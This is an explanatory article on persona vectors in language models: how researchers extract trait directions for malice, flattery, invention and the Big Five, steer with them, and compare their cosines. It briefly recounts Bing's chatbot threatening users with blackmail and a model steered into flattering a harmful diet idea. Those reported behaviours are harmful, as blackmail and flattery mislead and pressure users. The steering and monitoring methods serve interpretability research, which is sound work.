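# Persona vectors and the dimensions of an AI assistant's character

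## What is a direction for a character trait?

A persona vector, or trait direction, is a pattern in a language model's internal numbers that goes with a character trait. Researchers find it by comparing those numbers when the model writes answers that show the trait and when it writes answers that do not. They can then use the pattern to measure how far an answer leans towards the trait, or add it to the model's numbers as it writes to push the answer towards the trait. Researchers have mostly studied three traits: malice (called "evil" in the papers), which means wanting to harm, manipulate or cause suffering; flattery (sycophancy), which means telling users what they want to hear; and invention (hallucination), which means stating made-up facts as true.

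### Where a chat model's character comes from

Developers make a chat model in two stages. In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast body of text. The resulting base model continues text and doesn't necessarily answer questions. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows the difference with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Llama 3.1 405B answers George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the calendar for 2009, as a scraped web page might. Tülu 3 405B, which has gone through the second stage, gives Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

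In that second stage, post-training, developers fine-tune the model on example conversations, optimise it towards answers that people prefer, and reward it on tasks where a program can check the result. This produces the Assistant persona, the helpful character that a chat model plays by default. A persona here means a character with recognisable traits that a model adopts when it writes.

A language model can play many characters besides the Assistant. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) argues that the novels, screenplays, biographies and interviews in the training text provide a huge stock of character types, and that a model continues a dialogue as whichever character the dialogue so far suggests. The paper compares this to a game of twenty questions. If you ask a chat model to think of an object, guess for a while, then give up and ask for the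 answer, regenerating that last reply will sometimes produce a different object that fits all the earlier answers equally well. Similarly, the paper argues, the model starts with a range of possible characters, and each new line of dialogue narrows it. The paper also uses this account to explain why the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing threatened users with blackmail and declared its love for them in February 2023.

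Some later writers give post-training a larger role. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026), a philosophical paper on which entity in a language model could count as a mind, describes a "persona selection model" in which the whole repertoire of characters survives post-training, but post-training gives much more weight to the Assistant. On either view, a chat model can leave its default character, and we can ask whether anything measurable changes inside it when it does.

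### Activations and directions

A language model is a stack of layers. For every token it holds a list of numbers, called a vector, and each layer reads that vector and adds something to it. Researchers call this vector the residual stream, and "activations" here means its values at a given layer. GPT-2-XL, a small model by present standards, has 1,600 numbers per token, which can be pictured as an arrow from the origin in a space of 1,600 dimensions. An answer has many tokens, so researchers studying personas usually average the vectors over all of them to get one arrow per answer.

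Researchers hope that a concept corresponds to a direction in this space. The best-known early case comes from word vectors, the lists of numbers that older language software used to represent single words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen". In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) trace how this observation grew into a general claim that neural networks represent features of their input as directions. The strong form of the claim, that this holds for all features, is false as it stands because several language models represent the days of the week as a circle. A weaker form covers only some features, which makes it hard to refute. The survey lists sycophancy and hallucination among the features for which researchers have reported linear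 representations, in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 2 13B.

Lee and colleagues conclude that such a claim has a definite meaning only for a stated model, layer, definition of the feature and set of test data. One of their cases shows how much the definition matters. Researchers tried to read the board from the activations of a small model that had learned the board game Othello from records of games. They used a linear probe, a simple classifier based on one direction. The probe was 62 to 75 percent accurate at telling black stones from white, but 99 percent accurate at telling "my" stones from "your" stones. The model had represented the board by whose stones were whose, rather than by color. The same problem should concern anyone looking for a "malice" direction, because researchers chose that word, and the direction they get will depend on how they describe the trait and which answers they count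 as showing it.

### Two measurements, with invented numbers

The projection of an activation onto a direction is a single number that measures how far the activation lies along that direction. Geometrically, it is the position where a perpendicular dropped from the activation's tip meets the direction's line. It equals the dot product of the two vectors (the sum of their entry-by-entry products) divided by the length of the direction. Cosine similarity compares two directions by dividing their dot product by both lengths. It ranges from 1 (the same way) through 0 (at right angles, or orthogonal) to -1 (opposite ways). Lengthening an activation scales its projection but does not change its cosine similarity with the direction.

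Suppose a toy model had only three numbers per token. Every value in this example is invented.

- The malice direction is (2, 1, 2), with length 3.
- The flattery direction is (2, 2, -1), also with length 3.
- Some answer produces the activation (3, 0, 3).

The dot product of the two trait directions is 4 + 2 - 2 = 4, so their cosine is 4/9, or about 0.44, which means they are partly aligned. The activation's projection is (6 + 0 + 6)/3 = 4 on malice and (6 + 0 - 3)/3 = 1 on flattery, so this answer lies much further along the malice direction.

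In three dimensions, more than half of random pairs of arrows have a cosine further from zero than 0.44. In 1,600 dimensions, random pairs are almost always close to orthogonal, with cosines typically around 0.025 either way. So a cosine of 0.44 between directions in a real model would be a large overlap, and a cosine near zero is what one should expect of two unrelated directions. Lee and colleagues report that this weakened an earlier claim, which treated near-orthogonality between concepts as a finding about meaning. Two trait directions extracted by the same method may also both contain whatever the method contributes, such as the difference between playing a part and answering normally, and that alone would raise their cosine.

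A model would also have room for separate traits. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) describes the idea of superposition, in which a network can store more features than it has dimensions by using almost orthogonal directions, with some interference between them. According to *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026), the number of features that fit can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. So if malice and flattery turn out to share a direction, lack of room is a poor explanation.

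### Steering

Projection only reads. Steering intervenes: at a chosen layer, while the model writes, one adds a multiple of the direction to the activation. A positive multiple should strengthen the trait and a negative one weaken it. In the toy model, adding the malice direction once gives this:

| | Activation | Projection on malice | Projection on flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering | (3, 0, 3) | 4 | 1 |
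| After adding the malice direction | (5, 1, 5) | 7 | 2.33 |

Pushing the activation 3 units along the malice direction raised the flattery reading by 1.33, which is 3 times the cosine between the two directions (about 0.44). Whenever two directions overlap, steering along one changes the reading on the other by the size of the push times their cosine. This follows from arithmetic, but only an experiment can show whether the model's text also becomes more flattering, because later layers transform the activation nonlinearly.

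Steering changes what a model writes, but unevenly. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues presented a Llama 2 chat model with the opinion that people should eat only dessert at every meal. The model called this a great idea when they added the flattery direction and declined to recommend the diet when they subtracted it. They also gave the 13-billion-parameter chat model multiple-choice questions and measured the average probability it put on the answer showing the behaviour. For making things up, that probability was 0.54 without steering, 0.78 with the direction added and 0.42 with it subtracted. For flattery, the figures were 0.63, 0.60 and 0.56, so adding the direction did not increase flattery on this test. Adding larger multiples of a direction also made the writing worse, which limits how strongly anyone can usefully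 steer a model.

Changing a trait by pushing the model's activity along a direction is stronger evidence for that direction than predicting the trait from it. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) treat a direction that only predicts a concept as a correlation. They require an experiment that stimulates or suppresses the activity to show cause. Removing the direction and looking for a loss of the behavior tests whether the model needs it, and restoring it and looking for recovery tests whether it is sufficient.

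### Principal components

A single cosine describes how the directions for two traits are related. For hundreds of traits or characters, researchers use principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a cloud of points spreads out most, then the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to it, and so on. Each direction is a principal component and accounts for some share of the total variance. In a cigar-shaped cloud, one component accounts for nearly all of the variance, while in a ball-shaped cloud none stands out.

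In the toy example, the malice and flattery arrows and their exact opposites form a cloud of four points. The first principal component of this cloud is the direction (4, 3, 1), halfway between malice and flattery, and it accounts for 72 percent of the variance. The other 28 percent lies along (0, -1, 3), which separates the two traits. One axis therefore explains most of the variance, even though the cloud contains two distinct traits. Principal component analysis always produces orthogonal components, so their orthogonality is not evidence that the traits are independent. The components also depend on which points are included.

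### From word arithmetic to maps of characters

The arithmetic on word vectors dates from 2013. Steering a model that writes whole sentences came later, and a 2022 method needed a new numerical optimisation for every steering vector. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, replaced the optimisation with a subtraction. They ran the model on the prompts "Love" and "Hate", took the difference between the activations, and added it back while the model wrote about something else. When they added a wedding direction at the best layer, over 90 percent of GPT-2-XL's completions mentioned weddings, compared with about 2 percent without it. A couple of months later, Zou and colleagues ran principal component analysis on the differences between many paired prompts and used the leading component to detect concepts such as honesty. Panickssery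 and colleagues averaged the difference over many pairs of answers to the same question, which cancels much of what is specific to any one pair. They did this for seven behaviours, including sycophancy and hallucination. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, from the end of 2023, subtracted the model's average activation on a sample of training text instead of using an opposite. Every direction runs from one point to another, and these methods differ mainly in their choice of starting point.

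All of them still needed someone to supply examples. In 2025 Chen and colleagues automated that step and introduced the term "persona vector". In Lambert's account of their method, a researcher writes a short description of a trait, another language model turns it into instructions that elicit or suppress the trait, and the difference between the resulting answers gives the direction. Because a description was now enough, researchers could easily produce many directions. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, computed vectors for 275 roles and 240 traits in three models and mapped their positions relative to one another and to the Assistant.

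A map like that lets researchers ask whether malice, flattery and fabrication share one direction, a question that single directions could not settle. If they do, one measurement would show how far a model's character had strayed, steering it back on one trait would correct the others, and a training mistake that made it more flattering would also make it more malicious. If the directions are separate, each trait can go wrong alone, and a monitor for malice would miss a model that had only started to make up facts. Real directions may well fall in between, as the invented pair does at 0.44, and then the cosines, steering experiments and principal components may not all support the same answer.

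## How is a persona vector extracted and checked?

A persona vector is the difference between two averages, and most of the work goes into choosing what to average. Chen and colleagues (2025) standardized the procedure and applied it to malice, flattery and fabrication. Lu and colleagues extended it to 240 traits, and *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) adapted it to base models. Both later papers describe the steps in detail.

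### From a description to a direction

The description is a sentence or two long, like the earlier definitions of malice, flattery and invention. Moskvoretskii and colleagues' description of flattery, for instance, also covers changing one's stated beliefs to match what the listener seems to prefer.

A second language model turns the description into pairs of instructions, a list of questions and a scoring prompt for the judge, another language model that scores the answers. In each pair, one instruction calls for the trait and the other for its opposite. In the sample pair on rudeness from Lu and colleagues' template, one instruction tells the model to be harsh and not to soften its language, and the other tells it to stay polite even when it gives its true opinion. They asked for five pairs per trait, each covering a different aspect.

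For the trait of making things up, researchers might give a chat model a pair of opposing instructions, one to fill every gap in its knowledge with confident detail and the other to admit what it doesn't know. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so Moskvoretskii and colleagues used descriptions of a man called Alex instead. The malicious Alex wants other people to suffer, and the harmless one is a natural helper. The flattering Alex drops any opinion as soon as he senses disagreement, while the honest one changes his mind only when persuaded.

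The questions don't mention the trait. A question about what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash allows a malicious answer or a decent one, and a question about whether a friend's business idea is as brilliant as the friend believes allows a flattering answer. Both instructions are paired with the same questions, so the subject matter of the answers largely cancels in the subtraction. Moskvoretskii and colleagues kept a separate set of 20 questions for testing the vector.

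The model then answers the questions under each instruction. Lu and colleagues generated 2,400 answers per trait, which is what five pairs of instructions and 240 questions would produce. *Neural Transparency* (2025), which covers traits including flattery and making things up in the small model Llama-3.2-3B, used only 400 answers.

The judge reads each answer and either reports a refusal or scores the answer from 0 (no sign of the trait) to 100 (strongly present). Models sometimes ignore an instruction, so researchers filter the answers by score, but their rules differ. According to *Persona Matters* (2026), Chen and colleagues kept only answers that scored at least 50 for both the trait and coherence. *Neural Transparency* kept answers to the encouraging prompts if they scored above 50 and answers to the discouraging prompts if they scored below 50.

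Lu and colleagues applied their threshold to whole traits, keeping a trait if at least ten pairs differed by 50 points or more. (They write of pairs of system prompts, but each trait had only five of those, so they presumably mean pairs of answers.) Judging by the number of principal components they report, all 240 traits passed in Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and 239 passed in Gemma 2 27B.

Filtering matters most for a trait that the model resists showing. Suppose only 40 percent of the answers to the malicious instruction are actually malicious. If the other 60 percent resemble ordinary harmless answers, keeping them shrinks the vector to 40 percent of its length without changing its direction. If they are refusals, the vector also picks up the difference between refusing and helping, which changes its direction. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026)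 reports that standard extraction can fail altogether for malice in a model that refuses to show it.

Each remaining answer gives one activation at a chosen layer, averaged over the answer's tokens. Researchers average these activations over the answers that show the trait, do the same for the answers that don't, and subtract:

v = (1/|D⁺|) Σ h(x) − (1/|D⁻|) Σ h(x)

D⁺ is the set of answers that show the trait, and D⁻ is the set of answers that don't. |D⁺| and |D⁻| are the sizes of these sets. The first sum is over D⁺ and the second is over D⁻, and h(x) is the average activation for answer x. Repeating the calculation at every layer gives one vector per layer.

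Here is the calculation for the toy model with three numbers per token, again with invented values:

| Answer | Average activation | Projection on malice |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious answer to question 1 | (4, 1, 3) | 5 |
| Malicious answer to question 2 | (2, 3, 3) | 4.33 |
| Harmless answer to question 1 | (1, 0, 2) | 2 |
| Harmless answer to question 2 | (1, 2, 0) | 1.33 |

The malicious answers average (3, 2, 3) and the harmless ones (1, 1, 1). The difference is (2, 1, 2), the malice direction used earlier. Question 1 alone gives (3, 1, 1) and question 2 alone gives (1, 1, 3), and each has a cosine similarity of about 0.90 with the final vector.

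### Choices that change the result

**The negative prompt.** Lu and colleagues' template asks for the opposite of the trait, not just its absence. Their rudeness vector therefore runs from courtesy to rudeness, and the malice vector of Moskvoretskii and colleagues runs from a devoted helper to someone who enjoys causing pain. Subtracting such a vector from a model's activations may make the model kinder as well as less malicious. If the toy model's ordinary answers averaged (1, 2, 1), subtracting that average instead of the harmless one would give a vector of (2, 0, 2), which has a cosine of 0.94 with the original.

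**The form of the prompts** can matter much more. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted malice from OLMo-3-7B, an open model with public pretraining checkpoints, in three ways: from sketches of Alex, from short dialogues in which he speaks, and from stories. The cosine similarity between any two of the vectors was below 0.5, although all three made the model's text more malicious. The filter passed 72 percent of the pairs generated from sketches, 28 percent of those from stories, and 14 percent of those from dialogues.

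Which model writes the prompts seems to matter less. *PERSONA* (2026) steered Llama-3-8B with vectors extracted using prompts from several models, including compact open ones, and results on a personality benchmark were similar. But the comparison measured only steering, so the vectors themselves may still have pointed in different directions, as the three malice vectors did while steering about equally well.

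Moskvoretskii and colleagues repeated the extraction with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge instead of their usual GPT-4.1-mini. For each of their four traits, the new vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.93 with the original. This makes sense because the judge only decides which answers enter the averages, and two judges will mostly agree about clear cases.

The judge has much more influence on how strong the steering appears. Steering with the dialogue vector and testing on dialogues gave an average malice score of about 20 out of 100 with GPT-4.1-mini as judge and about 48 with DeepSeek. The two vectors were not quite identical, but their cosine similarity was 0.93, so most of that gap probably comes from the scoring. Effect sizes from papers that use different judges are therefore hard to compare.

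They also compared GPT-4.1-mini's judgments with people's, and the two agreed 91 percent of the time. But this test was easy because each comparison paired an answer the judge had scored below 20 with one it had scored above 70. It is therefore little evidence of how well the judge scores answers near the cut-off of 50. Zeng and colleagues' judge was gpt-oss-20b, which was also one of the two models they were studying. To check for bias from self-grading, they had gpt-oss-20b and GPT-4.1-mini score the same outputs from a third model and got similar curves. This check covered malice, flattery and invention, 3 of their 53 traits.

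Most of these researchers average activations over the tokens of the answer. An average over the prompt would include the instruction, and the vector might then represent the instruction's words more than the behaviour. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, followed Chen and colleagues in recording activations at the last token of the prompt, averaged over the prompt, and averaged over the answer. In their steering test, directions from the prompt average were the most reliable. Directions from the answer average gave smoother but less reliable changes, and directions from the last token didn't steer reliably. Since they found their directions by regression rather than by subtracting averages, this ranking may not carry over to persona vectors.

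**The layer.** Lu and colleagues used the middle layer of each model, and *Persona Matters* also chose a layer about halfway up. Some evidence suggests that the exact choice matters. In *Steering at the Source* (2026), trait directions changed gradually through the early layers and then sharply after one layer, the 20th in Qwen2.5-7B and the 14th in Llama-3.1-8B. The paper also tested steering each part of a layer separately, before its output joins the residual stream. Only the attention part, which moves information between tokens, had a substantial effect, and only at that layer (or, for invention in the Qwen model, one layer earlier).

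The best layer can also depend on the trait. In *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*, Zai, Wang and colleagues (2026) steered models along eight personality dimensions from Carl Jung's typology. In Llama-3.1-8B, the most effective layer ranged from the 5th for one dimension to the 18th for another. They reported results from the layer and strength that gave the widest range of scores, so their figures are best cases. Frising and Balcells found no systematic difference between layers in the much larger Llama 3.3 70B.

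**The strength of steering.** Papers measure strength in different units and add the vector in different places:

| | Unit of strength | Values used | Where the vector goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | The vector as extracted | 0 to 2.5 | One layer, throughout the answer |
| Moskvoretskii and colleagues | Average length of an activation at that layer | 0.15 to 0.7 | One layer, throughout the answer |
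| Zai and colleagues | Length of the activation itself | -1 to 1 in the first scan | One layer |
| Frising and Balcells | The regression direction | -0.4 to 0.4 | Every layer, last prompt token only |

The size of the push at a strength of 0.5 therefore depends on what the strength is measured against. In the toy model, half of the malice vector is a push of 1.5 units, while half the length of the activation (3, 0, 3) is a push of about 2.1 units. The usable range also differs between models, even when strength is measured the same way. Zai and colleagues found their extreme scores at strengths of up to 0.5 in Llama-3.1-8B but no more than 0.05 in Gemma-3-4B.

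Frising and Balcells got gibberish at strengths above 0.4, and Zai and colleagues discarded any setting at which the model completed fewer than 80 percent of its tasks. The limit is not always sharp. Of the three malice vectors from OLMo-3-7B, the one from character sketches raised malice the most on average, by 12.8 points, but produced the least coherent text, with an average coherence score of 56 compared with about 71 for the other two. Zeng and colleagues estimated that searching all layers and strengths takes around 10 hours of GPU time per trait.

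### Detecting a trait and producing it

Researchers can test a finished vector through detection and steering. To test detection, they project new answers onto the vector and check whether the answers that show the trait lie further along it. In the toy table, a threshold of 3 separates the malicious answers from the harmless ones, but this isn't a real test because those same four answers defined the direction. To test steering, researchers add the vector while the model answers neutral questions, with no instruction to show the trait, and the judge scores the answers.

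A steering test needs controls, since any large disturbance might change a model's behaviour. As controls, Moskvoretskii and colleagues steered with random directions and with vectors computed from the same answers after randomly swapping the labels "shows the trait" and "doesn't show it". The real vectors changed the trait scores 3 to 10 times as much as the controls did. For flattery, the real vector raised the score by 42.5 points, while the controls mostly lowered it. This is good evidence that the effect belongs to the specific direction, but that direction could still contain something else mixed with flattery.

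Frising and Balcells ran both kinds of test and got different results. They worked with the Big Five traits, which psychologists commonly use to describe human personality: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness. They had Llama 3.3 70B fill in a 50-item personality questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters. As Tony Soprano, for example, it disagreed with the statement "I feel little concern for others", and as Logan Roy, the media tycoon in *Succession*, it strongly agreed. This gave each character a score on each trait and a description in the character's own words. They then had the model answer ten general questions in line with each description, recorded the activations, and used linear regression to find the direction that best predicted the scores on each trait.

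The directions worked well as detectors. Frising and Balcells tested them on new prompts containing adjectives that psychologists associate with the high or low end of each trait. Projections onto the directions cleanly separated the high-end prompts from the low-end ones, especially in the middle to late layers.

The vectors were much less useful for steering. The model had to choose the five statements that fitted it best from a list of ten, half extraverted ("I am the life of the party") and half introverted ("I keep in the background"). Steering moved its choices in steps from one end of the scale to the other. But when the prompt also described an extraverted character, steering made no difference at any strength. It also had little effect on open-ended answers, such as an account of a difficult decision. Zai and colleagues summarise these results as effective probes but weaker steering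 vectors. They had more success in their own work, moving one score in Llama-3.1-8B from an unsteered 82 down to 40 and up to 92, but they measured this by questionnaire, where Frising and Balcells had also found that steering worked.

The weak steering may partly reflect how Frising and Balcells tested it. They judged the open-ended answers by inspection, without scoring them, so they could have missed a moderate effect. They also added the direction only at the last token of the prompt, whereas Zeng and colleagues and Moskvoretskii and colleagues kept adding it while the model wrote. The effect of adding it at one token may fade over a long answer. Still, the directions from the last token of the prompt separated the adjectives cleanly but failed to steer reliably, even on the list of statements.

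Part of the explanation could be mathematical. A good steering vector contains only the changes that the trait itself causes, but a good detector must also cancel whatever interferes with the reading. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first rises with extraversion and with the length of the question, and the second rises only with the length of the question. The best detector subtracts the second from the first, so its direction is (1, -1). Extraversion itself moves the activation along (1, 0), so steering along (1, -1) also lowers the second number, as if the question had become shorter.

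Subtracting the averages would give (1, 0) here, provided both sets of answers respond to the same questions. That direction measures the trait with more noise than the regression direction does, but steering with it changes less besides the trait. Regression is fitted to predict the trait as well as possible, so this difference could explain some of what Frising and Balcells saw. That is a guess, because they didn't test a difference in means.

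A direction that detects a trait well can also fail to steer it for other reasons. The later layers may not use the information the direction represents, in which case changing it has no effect on the text. And if the model already shows the trait by default, adding more of the direction can do little to increase it.

A vector can also steer well but detect poorly. The three malice vectors from OLMo-3-7B all steered the model towards malice, yet their cosines with one another were below 0.5. If activations varied equally in every direction, the readings from any two of these vectors would share less than a quarter of their variance, so an answer could look malicious on one and unremarkable on another. Strong steering needs only part of the vector to push later layers towards malice, and the rest may do little harm if it is irrelevant. When the vector is used for detection, the irrelevant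 part adds noise to every reading.

The two tests are still related. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found two properties of the extraction data that predict whether steering will work. One is how closely the differences between individual pairs of answers agree with the final vector (0.90 in the toy example). The other is how cleanly the two groups of answers separate, which is close to what a detection test measures. Poor separation is therefore a warning that steering may fail, and researchers can check for it before they try steering. Good separation makes success more likely but doesn't guarantee it, as the last-token directions in Llama 3.3 70B showed.

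## How strongly do trait directions correlate?

Published cosines between trait directions range from below 0.1, where the traits look almost independent, to about 0.75, where they look like versions of one trait. Some of this spread comes from the traits themselves, and much of the rest seems to come from how researchers extract the directions, which traits they compare and how they average the results.

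### Reading a cosine

Two random directions in a space of d dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√d in size. With 4,096 dimensions, as in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models, that is 1/64, or about 0.016. A cosine of 0.2 is about 13 times larger, so chance is a very poor explanation for it. It is still a weak relation, because the component of one direction along the other accounts for only 4 percent (0.2 squared) of the first direction's squared length. This percentage is the shared variance.

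| Cosine | Angle between the directions | Shared variance | Multiple of the typical random cosine in 4,096 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 87° | 0.25% | 3 |
| 0.2 | 78° | 4% | 13 |
| 0.4 | 66° | 16% | 26 |
| 0.6 | 53° | 36% | 38 |
| 0.75 | 41° | 56% | 48 |

The random baseline is too low, because a model's activations don't spread evenly over all their dimensions. If almost all the variation lay in 100 of the 4,096 dimensions, two random directions within those 100 would typically have a cosine of about 0.1. A fairer baseline would use vectors extracted in the same way but without a trait, such as the shuffled-label vectors that Moskvoretskii and colleagues used as controls for steering. The cosines among many such vectors would show how much overlap the model and the questions produce without any trait.

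Noise, by contrast, makes related traits look less related. If two measured vectors each have a cosine of 0.9 with the true directions for their respective traits, and their errors are unrelated, the cosine between them is only 0.81 times the cosine between the true directions. Researchers can estimate this loss by extracting the same trait twice in different ways. The three malice vectors from OLMo-3-7B had cosines below 0.5 with one another, so in that model a cosine of 0.4 between malice and another trait would be nearly as high as the cosine between two malice vectors.

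### Overlap among the Big Five

*PERSONA* used the method of Chen and colleagues on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and extracted a separate vector for each end of the Big Five traits. Extraversion, for example, has an outgoing vector and a solitary one, conscientiousness has dependable and careless, and emotional stability has calm and nervous. The vectors come from layer 20, where steering worked best. Opposite ends of a trait had strongly negative cosines, as one would expect, but some ends of different traits also overlapped heavily:

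| Pair | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Calm and dependable | 0.751 |
| Outgoing and careless | 0.635 |
| Nervous and careless | 0.601 |
| Calm and careless | -0.714 |

The paper describes its vectors as approximately orthogonal. Inventive did have little correlation with either nervous or careless, but calm and dependable share 56 percent of their variance, which is hard to reconcile with that description.

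Three of these four cosines measure nearly the same relation. Careless is roughly the opposite of dependable, and nervous is roughly the opposite of calm, so every pair except outgoing and careless compares emotional stability with conscientiousness. If the traits were exact opposites, those three cosines would have the same magnitude. Their magnitudes range from 0.60 to 0.75, which gives some idea of how inexact the opposites are.

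*PERSONA* attributes the overlaps to associations in the training text, where calm people tend to be reliable and outgoing people impulsive. The trait descriptions may also have contributed. The one for careless mentions being spontaneous, flexible and comfortable with improvisation, which suits a lively extravert better than someone who makes mistakes. But the descriptions can't explain why nervous and careless overlap, because the one for nervous includes watching for threats and worrying about potential problems, which should make a person more careful.

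Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025) published a full matrix for the Big Five in *Activation-Space Personality Steering*. They recorded the activation at the last token of existing texts labelled high or low on each trait. At every layer, they subtracted the average for the low texts from the average for the high ones. They then added the results across layers, giving more weight to the layers that best separated high from low. Their main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but they don't say which model produced the matrix. Neuroticism here is the reverse of emotional stability.

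| | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 0.334 | | | |
| Extraversion | 0.246 | 0.036 | | |
| Neuroticism | -0.554 | -0.411 | -0.456 | |
| Openness | 0.373 | 0.334 | 0.682 | -0.479 |

In both studies, emotional stability correlates with conscientiousness, although the cosine is smaller in this matrix, at 0.41. The results differ for extraversion, which is almost unrelated to conscientiousness in this matrix, at 0.036, whereas in *PERSONA* the outgoing vector was substantially aligned with the careless one. So at least one of the supposed stereotypes depends on the model, the trait descriptions or the example texts.

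Bhandari and colleagues also tried making all five directions orthogonal. This reduced the overlap but made steering much weaker, so they orthogonalised only the pairs with a cosine above 0.5. They concluded that some traits rely on shared structure that the model needs in order to respond sensibly to steering. Alternatively, the shared part may have produced much of the steering effect for each trait.

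*Do Personality Traits Interfere?* (2026), a follow-up by three of the same researchers, again found that the Big Five directions are dependent on one another, according to Zai and colleagues. It also found that geometric independence doesn't guarantee independent effects on behaviour.

### What the traits might have in common

If we replace neuroticism with emotional stability in the matrix from Bhandari and colleagues, all ten cosines become positive, with an average of 0.39. The five directions then point towards agreeableness, conscientiousness, extraversion, emotional stability and openness, which most people would call the desirable ends of these traits. This suggests that all five directions share a component.

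One possible cause of these correlations is the default Assistant persona. The unsteered model in *PERSONA* already scored 96 out of 100 for calm and 94 for dependable, but only 13 for nervous and 3 for careless. It therefore behaves much as usual when told to be calm or dependable, but has to play a different character when told to be nervous or careless. The calm and dependable vectors would then both point from a played character toward the default, and the nervous and careless vectors would both point away from the default. That alone would make the cosines positive between calm and dependable and between nervous and careless, and negative between calm and careless, as the paper found. It would also explain why inventive, on which the unsteered model scored an intermediate 63, was nearly unrelated to nervous and careless. One could test this explanation by removing whatever separates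 the default persona from played characters and recomputing the cosines.

The four traits other than neuroticism may also correlate partly because they share a cheerful readiness to do what the user asks. *Persona Non Grata* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extracted Big Five directions from Llama-3.1-8B, using 200 contrasting pairs for each trait, and compared them with the direction associated with refusing a request. Conscientiousness pointed furthest away from refusal, and neuroticism was the only trait that pointed towards it. The matrix shows the same split between neuroticism and the other four traits, but it comes from a different model and different example texts, so the match is only suggestive.

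A single shared component can't explain all the correlations between trait directions. If each direction were the sum of one common component and a remainder unrelated to the other remainders, the cosine between two traits would be the product of how strongly each one loads on the common component. Conscientiousness and extraversion have cosines of 0.411 and 0.456 with emotional stability, so their cosine with each other would have to be at least 0.411 × 0.456, or 0.19, but the measured value is 0.036. Extraversion and openness, whose cosine is 0.682, must also share something that conscientiousness lacks.

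The directions that Zai and colleagues extracted for Jung's eight personality dimensions also share a component. They extracted a direction for each of twelve pairs of dimensions, such as introverted thinking combined with extraverted intuition. They then approximated each pair's direction as a weighted sum of two single-dimension directions and measured the length of the remainder. A random vector of length 1 leaves a remainder of 1.00, because it has almost no component in any given plane. Using the pair's own two dimensions left 0.38 in Llama-3.1-8B, 0.35 in Qwen3-8B and 0.19 in Gemma-3-4B. Using two unrelated dimensions left 0.77, 0.77 and 0.38, respectively.

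Squaring those remainders gives the share of the direction that the unrelated dimensions did not explain. Those dimensions explained about 41 percent of a typical direction in the Llama and Qwen models and about 86 percent in the Gemma model. Zai and colleagues take this as a sign that directions for different dimensions share a component, and they suspect that Gemma's directions are generally more aligned.

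Some of that component may come from their questionnaire. They had each model play more than 2,100 fictional characters and fill in a questionnaire as each one. They found each direction by comparing the ten highest-scoring characters with the ten lowest-scoring. Statements in favour of a dimension made up 70 percent of its score and reversed statements 30 percent. A character who strongly agreed with everything would therefore score 70 out of 100 on all eight dimensions, and one who strongly disagreed with everything would score 30. Aladdin scored high on most of the dimensions. If the same agreeable characters kept appearing among the top ten, every direction would contain a general readiness to agree. This is a guess, because checking it would require the lists of selected characters.

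### Directions that come out nearly orthogonal

Frising and Balcells found much less overlap among the Big Five in Llama 3.3 70B. They compared directions from regression with directions from singular value decomposition, which finds where the data vary most, and noted that the regression directions overlapped little between traits. Noise alone doesn't explain the low overlap, because directions for the same trait at different token positions agreed reasonably well. They show the result for layer 18 and report the same pattern at other layers.

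*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) covers five traits of a model working as an agent: autonomy, tool use, persistence, risk calibration and deference. The largest cosine between any two trait vectors was 0.086, for autonomy and risk calibration, although steering one trait also affected behaviour on others. The vectors were built with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses each activation as a combination of a few features from a set of 16,384. Half of the squared length of the autonomy vector came from 48 features, and 113 or fewer accounted for half in every vector. Vectors built from so few features will be almost orthogonal if they mostly use different features.

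Both studies used directions fitted to predict a trait, while *PERSONA* and Bhandari and colleagues subtracted averages. The choice of method can reverse the sign of a cosine. Suppose a model had two numbers per token, extraversion moved the activation along (1, 0), and openness moved it along (0.6, 0.8). If the two traits vary independently in the data, subtracting averages recovers these two directions, and their cosine is 0.6. Regression also cancels the effect of the other trait, so its direction for each trait is at right angles to the direction in which the other trait moves the activation. This gives (0.8, -0.6) for extraversion and (0, 1) for openness, and their cosine is -0.6.

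Real activations have thousands of dimensions and plenty of noise, so the reversal will rarely be this clean. But a low cosine between two predictors only means that a researcher can measure the traits separately. Pushing the model towards one trait may still push it towards the other.

| | Model | Traits | Method | Layer | Cosines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PERSONA* | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Ten ends of the Big Five | Subtracting averages | 20 | Up to 0.751 between ends of different traits |
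| Bhandari and colleagues | Mainly Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Big Five | Subtracting averages | Weighted sum of layers | -0.554 to 0.682 |
| Frising and Balcells | Llama 3.3 70B | Big Five | Regression | 18 | Low between traits |
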